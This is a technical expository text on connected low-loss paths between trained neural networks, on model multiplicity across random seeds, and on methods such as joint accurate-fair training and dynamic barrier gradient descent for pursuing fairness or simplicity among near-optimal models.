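Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, reached a similar result with the nudged elastic band method from chemistry. The method starts with a chain of intermediate networks on the straight line between two trained networks. Each step moves every intermediate network down the part of the loss gradient perpendicular to the chain, so none can slide back towards the ends. It then spaces the networks evenly and adds more wherever the loss between neighbours is unexpectedly high.

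For ResNet-20 on CIFAR10, the highest training loss on the path averaged 0.032, compared with 0.016 at the ends, and the test error rose from 8.5% to 8.9%. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR100, the training loss rose about sevenfold, from 0.043 to 0.298, and the test error rose from 30.3% to 32.4%. Draxler and colleagues call such increases negligible because they are small compared with the loss of an untrained network, which is 4.6 on CIFAR100. These paths lie in a near-optimal set, so a developer can use them only if the added loss is within the tolerance.

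Barriers were lower in wider and deeper networks. In one of the narrowest networks, with a single convolutional layer of 12 channels, the test error on CIFAR10 rose by 2.2 points along the path.

A simpler model may explain why a path with a single bend is often enough to join two trained networks. In *The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron*, Annesi, Lauditi and colleagues (2023) studied a model whose weights must satisfy many random inequalities. When there are few inequalities relative to the number of weights, the direct path between two typical solutions violates some of them. But a small group of solutions that satisfy every inequality with room to spare have direct, error-free paths to almost all the others. Any two typical solutions can therefore be joined by a path that bends once, at a solution from this group. With more inequalities, this simple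 structure disappears.

### Whether the networks on a path behave differently

A path is of little use for fairness if every network on it makes the same predictions, and some paths are of this type. In a ReLU network without normalisation layers, multiplying all the weight matrices by t (and the bias of layer i by tⁱ) multiplies the final scores by a power of t. For t > 0, this leaves the predicted class unchanged. Shrinking one network almost to zero and then growing another from zero gives a path with almost no loss of accuracy, although the cross-entropy loss rises a great deal near the middle. Garipov and colleagues describe this construction to distinguish it from their own curves.

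The evidence that the paths contain different networks comes from ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. Averaging helps only if the networks make different mistakes. On CIFAR100, an ensemble of the two networks at the ends of a ResNet-164 path had a test error of 22.0%. An ensemble of 50 networks along the path reached 21.03%, about the same as an ensemble of three independently trained networks.

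The connected region also has more than one dimension. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) found low-loss regions shaped like higher-dimensional triangles, which connect many trained networks at once. These regions offer a variety of networks to choose from, but the methods don't favour fairer or simpler ones. They minimise only the primary loss along the path, so the second objective can rise or fall.

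### Why the straight line fails

Part of the barrier on the straight line comes from the order and scale of the hidden units. Consider a network with two hidden units that computes the absolute value of x:

|x| = 1·ReLU(1·x) + 1·ReLU(−1·x)

Network A has the incoming weights (1, −1) and the outgoing weights (1, 1). Network B has the same units in the opposite order, so its incoming weights are (−1, 1). Both compute |x|. Their midpoint has incoming weights (0, 0) and outputs zero for every input. If we swap B's units before averaging, the two networks are identical and the barrier disappears.

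Rescaling causes a similar problem. Network C has incoming weights (4, −4) and outgoing weights (1/4, 1/4), and it also computes |x|. The midpoint of A and C has incoming weights (2.5, −2.5) and outgoing weights (0.625, 0.625), so it outputs 1.5625·|x|. Reordering the units can't fix this. Before averaging, we have to divide C's incoming weights by 4 and multiply its outgoing weights by 4.

Two hidden units can be ordered in only two ways. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of orderings at about 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a network with three layers of 512 units. Two training runs of a network that size will almost never arrive at the same ordering by chance, even if they learn similar units.

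### Aligning neurons before interpolating

Earlier researchers had conjectured that the units of most networks trained by gradient descent can be reordered so that straight lines between the networks have no barrier. The barrier is the highest loss on a line minus the average loss of its two ends. *Git Re-Basin* tests this conjecture by reordering the units of one network to resemble another's.

Ainsworth and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the order of the units. The first pairs units that respond similarly to the training examples. The second, weight matching, pairs units with similar weights and needs no data. Finding the best pairing for all layers together is computationally intractable in general, so the algorithm solves one layer exactly while holding the others fixed, then repeats this for other layers until the pairing stops improving, which takes seconds to minutes. The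 third adjusts the order to lower the loss at the midpoint. It gave the best results but took far more computation.

All three methods removed the barrier between simple networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. On CIFAR10, weight matching removed it for very wide ResNets but not for ordinary-sized ones. On ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of artificial solutions that no reordering can connect by a low-loss straight line, so whether solutions can be connected this way depends on which solutions training finds as well as on the architecture. When alignment fails for real networks, we can't tell whether the algorithm missed a suitable ordering or none exists.

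Later work has extended the method in several directions:

- **More kinds of symmetry.** *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) allows rotations and other invertible transformations as well as reorderings. With these, it finds straight paths of low or zero barrier between independently trained vision transformers and between GPT-2 language models.
- **More than two networks.** Ainsworth and colleagues had aligned each network to the average of the others, but that average may itself have a high loss. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) merges networks in pairs instead, and then merges the results.
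- **Depth.** Straight-line connectivity after alignment improves with width but worsens with depth, according to the summary of earlier results in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025). For curved paths, Draxler and colleagues had found that depth helps.

Width may matter more than alignment. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged very wide networks without reordering their neurons. For ResNet-20 at 32 times its usual width, the averaged network was 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals on CIFAR10, compared with 5.1 points when they used weight matching. For VGG-11 at 16 times its usual width, the drops were 1.3 points without weight matching and 7.0 points with it.

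Their explanation is that the two networks operate side by side inside the averaged network. When the networks are very wide, the signals from one fall almost entirely in the null space of the other's next weight matrix, so the two hardly interfere. Layer ℓ of the averaged network then outputs 2^(−ℓ) times the sum of the two networks' outputs at that layer. The final scores are too small, which raises the cross-entropy loss, but multiplying them all by one constant corrects this without changing any predicted class. The effect disappeared when the networks were trained with weaker weight decay, so it depends on the training method as well as the width.

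In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) look for the reordering that makes the two networks interfere least, rather than the one that makes them most alike. This reduces the width needed for merging. The method also merges networks trained on different data, such as one trained on handwritten digits and one on pictures of clothing, where weight matching works poorly.

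Alignment alone cannot make a network fairer, because reordering and rescaling its neurons leaves every prediction unchanged. Averaging the aligned networks does change predictions, but the effect is limited when the merged model behaves like an ensemble. If its score is the average of the two models' scores, the difference between the groups' average scores is also the average of the two original differences. For example, if one model favours group 0 by 10 points and the other by 6, the merged model favours it by 8. Such a merge can remove the gap only if the original models favour different groups. Ainsworth and colleagues ask whether merged models inherit the biases of the models they combine, and recommend a thorough audit of any merged model.

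Symmetries that hold only on the data leave more room for a second objective. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, studied networks whose architecture rules out reordering units, for example because some units do not receive certain inputs. A unit that does not receive one pixel may still recover its value from neighbouring pixels that usually vary with it. Units can then swap roles almost perfectly on realistic images, but the resulting functions differ on images where those pixels do not vary together. This is the unseen-input freedom described earlier, and it remains even when the architecture removes the exact symmetries.

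### Looking for a simpler network along the path

In 2022, participants in a research sprint of the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme, which trains AI safety researchers, tried to use these paths to find a network that is both optimal and easy for people to understand. One possible criterion for being easy to understand is that the network still works after pruning. For example, if all outgoing weights of a unit are zero, the unit can be removed without changing the network's output. If the set of such networks overlaps with the solution set, a developer could move to a network in both sets, remove the unit and repeat.

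In one project, the team trained two copies of PreResNet20, an image classifier with about 270,000 parameters, and connected them with a Bezier curve using Garipov and colleagues' method. They then multiplied the Hessian by the direction of the curve at various points. On a curve of exact minima the gradient is zero everywhere, so it does not change along the curve, and this product must be zero:

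H(φ(t)) · φ′(t) = 0

The team found that the product was smaller than in the other directions they tested, but not zero, and they suspected measurement noise. The loss along the curve is only nearly constant, so a simpler possibility is that the points on it are not exact minima and the gradient, though small, varies between them. The team did not search the curve for a more interpretable network.

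Their mathematical argument also contained a mistake. They assumed that the loss is a submersion, a function whose derivative is never zero, and concluded that the set of optimal networks is a smooth surface. But the derivative of the loss is zero at any minimum, so a submersion has no minima. A reader pointed this out and gave the counterexample x²y², which is the loss of the two-weight network when its label is 0. The authors accepted the correction. Cooper's theorem avoids the mistake because its condition applies to the individual errors, not the loss.

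The same reader showed that optimal settings can be connected for a trivial reason. The example is a network that contains two complete copies of a model and one extra weight that sets how often it uses each copy. When the network always uses the first copy, the second can change freely without affecting the loss, and vice versa. A low-loss path therefore connects any two optimal settings, but the combined network is no easier to understand than the original model.

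Udell, Park and NickyP (2022), in *Finding Skeletons on Rashomon Ridge*, tested the hypothesis that all networks in a connected low-loss region share a "skeleton", a small set of essential weights. They argued that a network's internal mechanism cannot change along the region because each small step keeps the loss constant. Pruning everything inessential from two separately trained networks should then make them alike.

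They trained two networks on CIFAR10, then continued training with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many weights towards zero. They then deleted all weights smaller than a threshold of up to 0.05 and reported that this did not significantly reduce accuracy. They compared the pruned networks by feeding them handwritten digits, which neither had seen in training, and measuring the cosine similarity of their outputs. Most pairs scored above 0.6, but pruning did not make the two families of networks converge. They concluded that their data did not support a shared skeleton.

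They had already considered the objection that a network might contain two independent mechanisms and shift gradually from one to the other. They thought this unlikely in an optimal network, because using the second mechanism as well could reduce the loss further. That argument fails for a perfect fit, where the loss is already at its minimum whether or not spare units exist. Charlie Steiner suggested in a comment that unused units could change into an entirely different model, which would then take over smoothly from the original. Park agreed that this was possible. This process is the spare-unit exchange from the last section, with a whole model instead of one unit.

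The experiment produced smaller networks, which is some progress on a second objective. But the reduction in size came from the penalty and the pruning, neither of which requires a path between trained networks.

### A line from an accurate network to a fair one

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, built the second objective into the path itself. They train two sets of weights together, ω₁ for accuracy and ω₂ for fairness, and use the straight line between them:

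θ = (1 − α)ω₁ + αω₂

After training, a user picks any α from 0 to 1 and gets a model with the corresponding balance, without training again. The loss is

L = L_ce(θ) + α·L_f(θ) + β·cos²(ω₁, ω₂)

Here L_ce is the cross-entropy loss and L_f is the demographic parity gap in average scores. The last term is smallest when the two sets of weights are at right angles, which keeps the ends different. Each batch uses a new random α. ω₁ receives the gradient at θ multiplied by 1 − α, and ω₂ receives it multiplied by α. The fair end therefore learns mostly from batches in which fairness has a large weight, though both ends still train for accuracy.

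Joint training makes a straight line possible. When Han and colleagues trained an accurate model and a fair model separately and interpolated between them, the error was high at the midpoint, as in the 2018 experiments.

They tested the method on census records, face photographs and online comments. The census tasks include predicting income in UCI Adult (48,842 people), KDD Census (299,285) and ACS-Income (265,171 for one year of data and 1,315,945 for five). For the 202,599 photographs in CelebA, the model predicts whether a face is labelled attractive or smiling. On most tasks, the method's trade-off between error and the parity gap was about as good as that of 20 separate models, each trained with a different fixed fairness penalty.

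On average, training the line took 36% longer than training one ordinary model. For ACS-Employment, where the task is to predict who has a job, the timing table lists 4.25 seconds for the line and 3.53 for one ordinary model, so 100 ordinary models would take about 353 seconds. The abstract lists 3.53 seconds for the line and 425 for the 100 models, so the two times appear to be swapped there.

Han and colleagues report that the error rises gradually along the line as the gap falls. In their plots for ACS-Income with gender as the protected attribute, the error rises by about one percentage point from one end to the other, while the gap falls by roughly two points or more. For CelebA with gender, the error rises by about five points and the gap falls by ten or more. Only the accurate end of the line is therefore likely to lie within a tight tolerance.

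On UCI Adult, KDD Census and CelebA, some models on the line had both a lower error and a smaller fairness gap than a model trained for accuracy alone. But the networks for UCI Adult and KDD Census were trained for only two passes through the data, so longer or better-tuned training for accuracy alone might have closed the accuracy difference.

Much of the drop in accuracy comes from the loss itself, which measures the parity gap on the training data. A network that fits those data perfectly can reduce the gap only by fitting them less accurately. In the earlier example of two training people with the answers 1 and 0, minimising the average squared error plus α times the gap moves each output towards the other by α, for α up to 1/2. The average squared error is then α², so the choice of α sets the tolerance. Extra parameters cannot improve this trade-off, because it depends only on the outputs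 for the training examples, not on the weights that produce them.

This applies to the CelebA experiments, which used ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, far more than the number of images. Many different functions of this network can fit the training labels, but a parity term computed on the training images has the same value for all of them. The term could favour some of these functions over others only if it were computed on examples whose labels the network does not also have to fit.

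## Networks that score alike and behave differently on other inputs

A fairness term computed on new examples can distinguish between networks that fit the training data perfectly only if those networks give different outputs on the new examples. In principle, the outputs can differ enormously. One network that fits the CIFAR10 training images perfectly misclassifies every test image. Ordinary training does not find that network, so experiments are needed to measure how much trained networks differ in practice.

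### Fifty networks with different random seeds

D'Amour et al. (2022) carried out the best-known experiment of this kind in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is not used in training. Developers often treat such models as interchangeable.

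One study trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. On the standard test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, so two copies picked at random would typically differ by nearly three points. A developer could not tell from the standard test results which copy would be more accurate on pixelated images.

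The spread was small on some unfamiliar inputs. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings, the average accuracy was 25.9% and the standard deviation was 0.2 points, so choosing among the 50 copies would hardly help. Even for pixelated images, most of the drop from 76% to 20% is common to all the copies. If their scores follow a normal curve, the best of 50 would be only about five points above the average.

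D'Amour et al. found similar variation in other fields. Models that detect diabetic eye disease varied more in accuracy on images from a camera type absent from their training data than on the standard test. Language models with near-equal test scores differed in how much they relied on associations between gender and occupation. D'Amour et al. argue that developers can therefore add requirements to training without necessarily losing performance on the standard test.

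### Conflicting predictions for the same person

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) measured how often similarly accurate models disagree about individual cases in five kinds of medical image. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they trained 50 models from the same pretrained network, changing only the random starting weights of the last layer. They then counted the images on which the 50 models did not all give the same diagnosis.

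Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) used a similar measure in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained 100 networks at a time, kept those whose test accuracy was within a set tolerance of the best, and counted the examples on which at least two disagreed. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied 78 models that predict whether a released prisoner will return to prison for a new offence. These are linear models that add up points for 43 features, not neural networks.

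| Task and model | Models compared | Average accuracy | Cases with conflicting predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, ConvNeXt | 50 | 99.2% | 1.2% |
| Breast ultrasound, EfficientNetB2 | 50 | 88.5% | 50% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), ResNet-20 | up to 100 | about 93% | mostly under 20% |
| CIFAR10, ResNet-20 | up to 100 | about 86% | up to about 50% |
| Return to prison, linear model | 78 | about 65% for the models that started the search | about 30% |

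A case counts as conflicting if even one model's prediction differs from the rest, so the figures in the last column can rise but not fall as more models are compared. The chance that two randomly chosen models disagree is a more stable measure, and it is much lower. In the recidivism study, two randomly chosen models disagreed on a random person 9% of the time, while at least two of the 78 models disagreed on about 30% of people.

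Accuracy limits how often models can disagree. Two models that each make mistakes on 10% of cases can disagree on at most 20%, when their mistakes never coincide. Singh and Castillo proved the corresponding limit for any number of models. For a large pool with average error e, the average disagreement between pairs is at most about 2e(1 − e). At an error of 35%, roughly that of the models their search started from, the limit is about 46%, far above the observed 9%. The models made largely the same mistakes even though they gave very different numbers of points to the same features. They disagreed mostly about people close to the cutoff between predicting return and predicting no return. Singh and Castillo suggest that their search may have limited the disagreement, because every model had to satisfy extra conditions. For example, no feature that marks a higher risk could lower a person's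 score.

Singh and Castillo then used the disagreement to give prisoners the benefit of the doubt, assigning each person the lowest risk score from any of the 78 models. Compared with the models the search started from, this policy wrongly labelled 27.8% of non-reoffenders as likely to reoffend instead of 43.0%, but it missed 31.1% of reoffenders instead of 17.0%. Balanced accuracy, which gives the two groups equal weight, was almost the same, at 70.6% for the policy and 70.0% for the starting models. Whether the policy makes predictions worse overall therefore depends on how much each kind of error matters.

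The medical results also depend on what counts as equally good. Lockfisch and colleagues treat two models as equally valid unless the confidence intervals for their accuracies are clearly separate. This standard is generous for breast ultrasound, which had only 156 test images. The best ResNet50 had an error of 9.6%, and a model with an error of up to about 21.8% would still count as equally good. For abdominal CT scans, with 8,825 test images, the corresponding range for ConvNeXt was only 4.0% to 4.9%. They also applied McNemar's test, which compares two models image by image, and found that only 12.2% of the alternative ConvNeXt models were indistinguishable from the best one on the CT images. Some of the conflicting diagnoses may therefore come from models that are worse.

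Apicella and colleagues separated three sources of randomness: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. On tabular data, changing the starting weights gave the fewest near-optimal models, but their predictions conflicted the most. Changing the order or the dropout gave more near-optimal models, which agreed more often. The number of equally good models is therefore a poor guide to how differently they behave. The sources of randomness mattered less for image data, but the image and tabular experiments also used different architectures, so either the data or the architecture could have caused the difference.

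### How alike trained networks are

Lockfisch and colleagues found that larger networks disagreed less than smaller ones where the extra parameters improved accuracy, and about as much elsewhere. They compared EfficientNets with 5.3 million and 19.5 million parameters on five datasets. With the larger network, accuracy on retinal scans rose from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. On breast ultrasound, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1% and unanimous agreement by 12.8 points. On the other three datasets, both measures changed by less than one point.

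Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2024) also found strong similarities in a much larger comparison, *The training process of many deep networks explores the same low-dimensional manifold*. They trained networks on CIFAR10 in 2,296 configurations that differed in architecture, size, training algorithm, regularisation and starting weights. They saved each network about 70 times during training, which gave 151,407 snapshots. Each snapshot lists the probabilities that the network assigns to the ten classes for each of the 50,000 training images. The ten probabilities for an image must sum to one, so only nine are free, and each snapshot is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions.

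Although this space is large, three dimensions accounted for 76% of the structure in the distances between snapshots, and 50 dimensions for 98%. For predictions on the test images, the figures were 63% and 95%. Networks with the same architecture tended to get the same test images wrong. Larger networks followed nearly the same path as smaller ones of similar design, but faster. Even networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the common path when trained on the true labels. The weights had no such simple pattern across different random starts, so networks can be far apart in weight space while making similar predictions.

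Much of the structure that the three dimensions capture is progress through training, so the 76% figure does not measure how similar finished networks are. The snapshots run from the start of training, when a network gives all classes about the same probability, to the end, when it gives nearly all the probability to the right class. Differences between finished networks are small by comparison, but they are larger on new data. Among networks with a training error of at most 10%, the final predictions were at most 0.02 from the true labels on the training images but up to 0.58 away on the test images. Distance here is half the cross-entropy loss.

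These results are compatible with Apicella and colleagues' finding that 50% of cases in the same dataset were conflicting. Two of their networks may agree on most images, even if at least one network out of 100 gives a different answer on many of them. Lockfisch and colleagues cite an earlier result that two independently trained networks disagree about as often as either makes a mistake, provided that the confidence of a group of such networks matches its accuracy. At 86% accuracy, they would disagree on about 14% of images.

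Mao and colleagues suggest that networks follow a common path because a few patterns account for most of the variation in typical datasets, and because standard training starts every network from nearly the same predictions. Networks then learn the same easy images first and the same difficult ones last. If this is right, standard training reaches only a small part of the solution set, even when it is repeated with new seeds.

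Networks of different widths can also converge on the same predictions. Vyas and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths at Realistic Scales*, trained networks on a stream of fresh examples. On a very large set of CIFAR-like images, the predictions of sufficiently wide networks agreed on individual test images throughout training. On ImageNet and in language modelling, they diverged later in training. Part of this divergence came from the random starting weights and shrank in proportion to 1/width. Wide networks trained on fresh examples therefore differ less than the dimension count suggests.

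### The single best function

With unlimited data, the room for different behaviour disappears altogether at the exact minimum of the squared loss. Let m(x) be the average outcome among people with input x. If 80% of applicants with certain details repay, m(x) is 0.8 for those details. The expected squared loss of any function f then splits into two parts:

E[(f(x) − y)²] = E[(f(x) − m(x))²] + E[(m(x) − y)²]

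The cross term is zero because the outcomes y average to m(x) at each x. The right-hand part measures how unpredictable the outcomes are, and no model can change it. The other part is zero only if f equals m everywhere except possibly on a set of inputs with total probability zero. For the applicants above, a score of 0.8 gives an expected squared error of 0.16 and a score of 0.7 gives 0.17. The extra 0.01 is the square of the second score's error of 0.1.

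Many settings of a network's weights may still reach m, but they all have the same fairness gaps in the population. The cross-entropy loss also has a single best function, the true probability of each outcome. Exact optima can differ only on inputs that never occur in the data. Heavily pixelated photographs are close to such inputs for a network trained on ordinary ones, which helps explain why D'Amour et al. found much more variation on them than on the standard test.

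Lockfisch and colleagues call m the Bayes optimal predictor and point out that nobody can attain it in practice, because the true distribution is unknown. Finite data, thresholds and a tolerance each restore the freedom to choose different behaviour.

### Finite data and thresholds

With finite data, two perfect fits can give a new applicant different scores, as in the three-weight model. At most one score can equal the true average outcome for applicants with that input, so when the scores differ, at least one model is wrong about the probability. A small test set may not show whether the fairer model is also the more accurate one, so choosing the fairer model can appear to lose no accuracy even when it does. More data can reveal the difference in accuracy.

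A threshold leaves a more durable freedom to change the scores, because accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls. Suppose everyone in one group has a repayment probability of 0.9, everyone in the other has 0.6, and the lender approves scores of at least 0.5. A model that scores everyone at 0.75 makes the same decisions as the best function, so it has the same accuracy, but the gap in average scores between the groups falls from 0.3 to zero. However, closing the gap doesn't help any applicant, because the lender's decisions stay the same.

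Changing decisions usually lowers accuracy. If a person's repayment probability is p, reversing the more accurate decision lowers the expected accuracy for that person by |2p − 1|, which is zero at p = 0.5 and small nearby. Suppose a lender approves 60% of one group and 50% of another group of the same size. It could close the gap by approving another tenth of the second group. If these people's repayment probabilities lie between 0.45 and 0.5 and average 0.475, each reversal lowers expected accuracy by 0.05 on average. They make up 5% of all applicants, so overall accuracy falls by 0.25 percentage points.

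Closing the same gap would lower accuracy much more if few people were close to the threshold. If the additional people had an average repayment probability of 0.2, accuracy would fall by three percentage points. The recidivism models disagreed mostly about people near the threshold, where changing a decision reduces accuracy least.

### What a tolerance allows

If we allow a small increase in squared loss, we can change the scores themselves. Suppose two groups are equally large, and a model starts from the best function m. Raising all scores in one group by 0.1 and lowering all those in the other by 0.1 changes the gap in average scores by 0.2. Each score is now 0.1 away from its best value, so the expected squared loss rises by only 0.1² = 0.01.

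In general, let a and b be the changes in the two groups' scores. The gap changes by D = a − b, and the loss rises by (a² + b²)/2. This increase is smallest when the groups share the change equally, with a = D/2 and b = −D/2, which gives

added loss = D²/4

Moving some members of a group further than others cannot reduce the mean squared change in scores, because the average of the squares is never less than the square of the average. If one group makes up a share p of the population, changing the gap between the groups by D requires a mean squared change of at least p(1 − p)D². For a group of 10% and a change of 0.2 in the gap, this minimum is 0.0036, and the smaller group's scores change by 0.18 while the larger group's change by 0.02. The formulas assume that the shifted scores remain allowed. A score of 0.95, for example, cannot rise by 0.1 if scores have to be probabilities.

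The added loss grows with the square of the change in the gap, so small changes add very little. With equal groups, changing the gap by 0.02 adds 0.0001 to the loss, a hundredth of what a change of 0.2 adds. A tolerance of ε in the loss allows the gap to change by up to 2√ε, as it did for the two training people in the first section.

The calculation also shows how a real model can become fairer without increasing its loss. Suppose an existing model scores one group 0.05 too high and the other 0.05 too low. Correcting both errors reduces the gap by 0.1 and lowers the loss by 0.0025. Moving each group's scores another 0.05 in the same direction reduces the gap by a further 0.1 and returns the loss to its original value. The gap is now 0.2 smaller at the same loss as the existing model, but that loss is 0.0025 higher than the best function's. A claim that a model became fairer without increasing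 its loss therefore depends on how good the original model was.

### When minimising the loss already serves a second objective

A network with a low enough loss must already do well on some secondary objectives, such as multicalibration. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often the outcome occurs, so that, for example, about 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 repay. It is multicalibrated if this also holds approximately within each of a large collection of groups, which may overlap. Correcting a group's scores to match its outcomes improves both the treatment of the group and the loss, so a network with a low enough loss has little left to correct.

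*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) connects this property to the squared loss through a function c(x, f(x)), called an auditor. It takes a person's input and score and returns a number between −1 and 1. An auditor can pick out, for instance, people in one group with scores near 0.7. The size of the violation that it detects is

β = E[c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x))]

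If β is not zero, we can correct the model by replacing f with f + βc and moving any result outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end of that range. Without this last step, the new loss is

L(f) − 2β·E[c · (y − f)] + β²·E[c²]

The middle term equals −2β², and the last term is at most β² because c² is at most 1, so the loss falls by at least β². Moving scores back into the allowed range cannot raise the loss, because every outcome is 0 or 1.

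The example with two equal groups reaches this bound. Suppose a model scores one group 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low. An auditor that returns c = −1 for the first group and c = 1 for the second gives β = 0.1. Adding 0.1c to the model's scores restores the best function and lowers the loss by 0.01, which equals the increase we calculated for a change of 0.2 in the gap.

One neural network can feed its output into another, so if a small network can compute the auditor, attaching it to the original network gives a slightly larger network that computes the corrected scores. If the best network of a given size has a violation larger than β, the best network of the slightly larger size therefore has a loss lower by more than β². This can happen at only a limited number of sizes, because the best network's squared loss is at most 0.25, which a network achieves by always outputting 0.5,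 and it cannot fall below zero. With β = 0.05, each violation implies a drop of more than 0.0025. If we keep increasing the size by a fixed amount large enough to add the auditor, violations larger than 0.05 can therefore occur at fewer than 100 of the sizes. At every other size, minimising the loss gives multicalibration within 0.05 without a fairness term.

The result also covers networks that are only close to the best for their size. If the loss is within ε of the lowest for that size, and making the network larger could reduce that lowest loss by at most α, the violation is at most of the order √(α + ε). An ε of 0.01 can therefore allow a violation of about 0.1 even if a larger network would not reduce the lowest loss. Ordinary training may not get that close. The theorem also concerns the loss over the whole population, and a network that fits its training data perfectly can still have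 a large loss on new people and be badly calibrated for them.

Small groups get little protection, because β averages the error over everyone. If scores are 0.4 too low for a group that makes up 5% of the population, an auditor that returns 1 for that group and 0 for everyone else finds a violation of only 0.02. The guarantee also covers only groups and score ranges that a small enough network can pick out.

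Multicalibration can conflict with demographic parity when the groups repay at different rates. In the earlier example with rates of 80% and 60%, the function with the lowest squared loss has a gap of 0.2 between the groups' average scores. If the groups are of equal size, closing that gap raises the loss by at least 0.01, however many parameters the network has.

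## Minimising a second loss among the minimisers of the first

Training a network repeatedly with new random seeds is an inefficient way to find one that also does well on a second objective, because nothing in the training favours that objective. A more direct approach is to minimise the secondary loss L₂ while keeping the primary loss L₁ at its lowest value:

minimise L₂(w) subject to L₁(w) = min L₁

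Researchers call this lexicographic optimisation, after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The optimisation literature also uses the name simple bilevel optimisation. The problem is hard for a neural network because nobody can write down its solution set, and the lowest value of L₁ is often unknown in advance. In *Automatic and Harmless Regularization with Constrained and Lexicographic Optimization*, Gong, Liu and Liu (2021) introduced dynamic barrier gradient descent, which needs neither the solution set nor the lowest value of L₁.

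### Choosing the direction of each step

Each step moves the weights from w to w − ηv, where η is the step size. Ordinary training uses v = ∇L₁. Gong and colleagues instead choose v by solving a small constrained problem:

minimise ‖∇L₂ − v‖² subject to ∇L₁ · v ≥ φ

The step therefore follows the secondary gradient as closely as it can while still lowering the primary loss. For a small step, L₁ falls by about η(∇L₁ · v), so φ sets the minimum rate at which the primary loss falls. φ is called the "dynamic barrier", and it changes during training. For the lexicographic problem, a simple choice is φ = β‖∇L₁‖². With the default β = 1, the primary loss must fall at least as fast as in ordinary gradient descent with the same step size.

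The small problem has an exact solution:

v = ∇L₂ + λ∇L₁, where λ = max((φ − ∇L₁ · ∇L₂) / ‖∇L₁‖², 0)

If following ∇L₂ alone already lowers L₁ fast enough, λ is zero. Otherwise the formula adds just enough of the primary gradient to meet the requirement. Each step needs both gradients, but the method has no penalty weight to tune.

The same formula works if the developer accepts any primary loss up to a level c. The barrier then becomes φ = α(L₁ − c) for some positive α. While L₁ is above c, it must keep falling. Once it is below c, the barrier is negative and L₁ may rise again at a limited rate.

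*Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026) stays as close as possible to the primary gradient while guaranteeing each secondary objective a minimum share of its fastest possible progress. With two losses, this is the dynamic barrier step with the roles of the two losses exchanged, apart from a rescaling of the gradients. Because the constraint protects the secondary loss, the method raises the primary loss when the two gradients point in opposite directions.

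### Two steps worked by hand

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, with primary loss L₁ = x² and secondary loss L₂ = y − x. L₁ is flat in the y direction, and the gradient of L₂ is (−1, 1) everywhere, so either increasing x or decreasing y lowers L₂. Increasing x raises L₁ when x is positive, but decreasing y leaves L₁ unchanged.

At x = 1 the primary gradient is (2, 0). The product ∇L₁ · ∇L₂ is −2 and the barrier is 4, so

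λ = (4 + 2)/4 = 1.5 and v = (−1, 1) + 1.5 × (2, 0) = (2, 1)

At x = 0.01 the primary gradient is (0.02, 0), the product is −0.02 and the barrier is 0.0004, so

λ = (0.0004 + 0.02)/0.0004 = 51 and v = (−1, 1) + 51 × (0.02, 0) = (0.02, 1)

Almost all the movement is now along the flat direction. The weight λ has grown 34-fold, but the correction λ∇L₁ has shrunk from (3, 0) to (1.02, 0). For any positive x, the update direction is (2x, 1), so x shrinks exactly as it would in ordinary training while y moves at full speed.

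A penalty method minimises L₁ + cL₂ for a fixed c. Its gradient here is (2x − c, c), so x settles at c/2 instead of 0, and y moves at speed c. With c = 0.1, the primary loss stays at 0.0025 and the weights move along the flat direction at a tenth of the speed. A smaller c reduces this loss but slows the movement further.

### Where the method stops

At the solution of an ordinary constrained problem, the two gradients usually cancel: ∇L₂ + λ∇L₁ = 0 for some finite λ. This condition is too strict for the lexicographic problem. The primary gradient is zero at every minimum of L₁, so the secondary gradient would have to be zero as well. The correct condition uses the Hessian H of the primary loss:

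∇L₂ + Hω = 0 for some vector ω

Equivalently, ∇L₂ has no component in the null space of H, so moving along a flat direction does not reduce the secondary loss to first order.

In the three-weight model from the first section, the perfect fits are (1 − t, 1 − t, t) and the null space consists of the multiples of (−1, −1, 1). If L₂ is the sum of the squared weights, its gradient is 2w, and the dot product of the gradient with (−1, −1, 1) is 2(3t − 2). This is zero only at t = 2/3, the smallest-norm fit. If L₂ is the squared gap between the two new people, (w₁ − w₃)², the dot product is −4(1 − 2t), which is zero only at t = 1/2, the fair fit. If L₂ depends only on the training outputs, the dot product is zero at every perfect fit.

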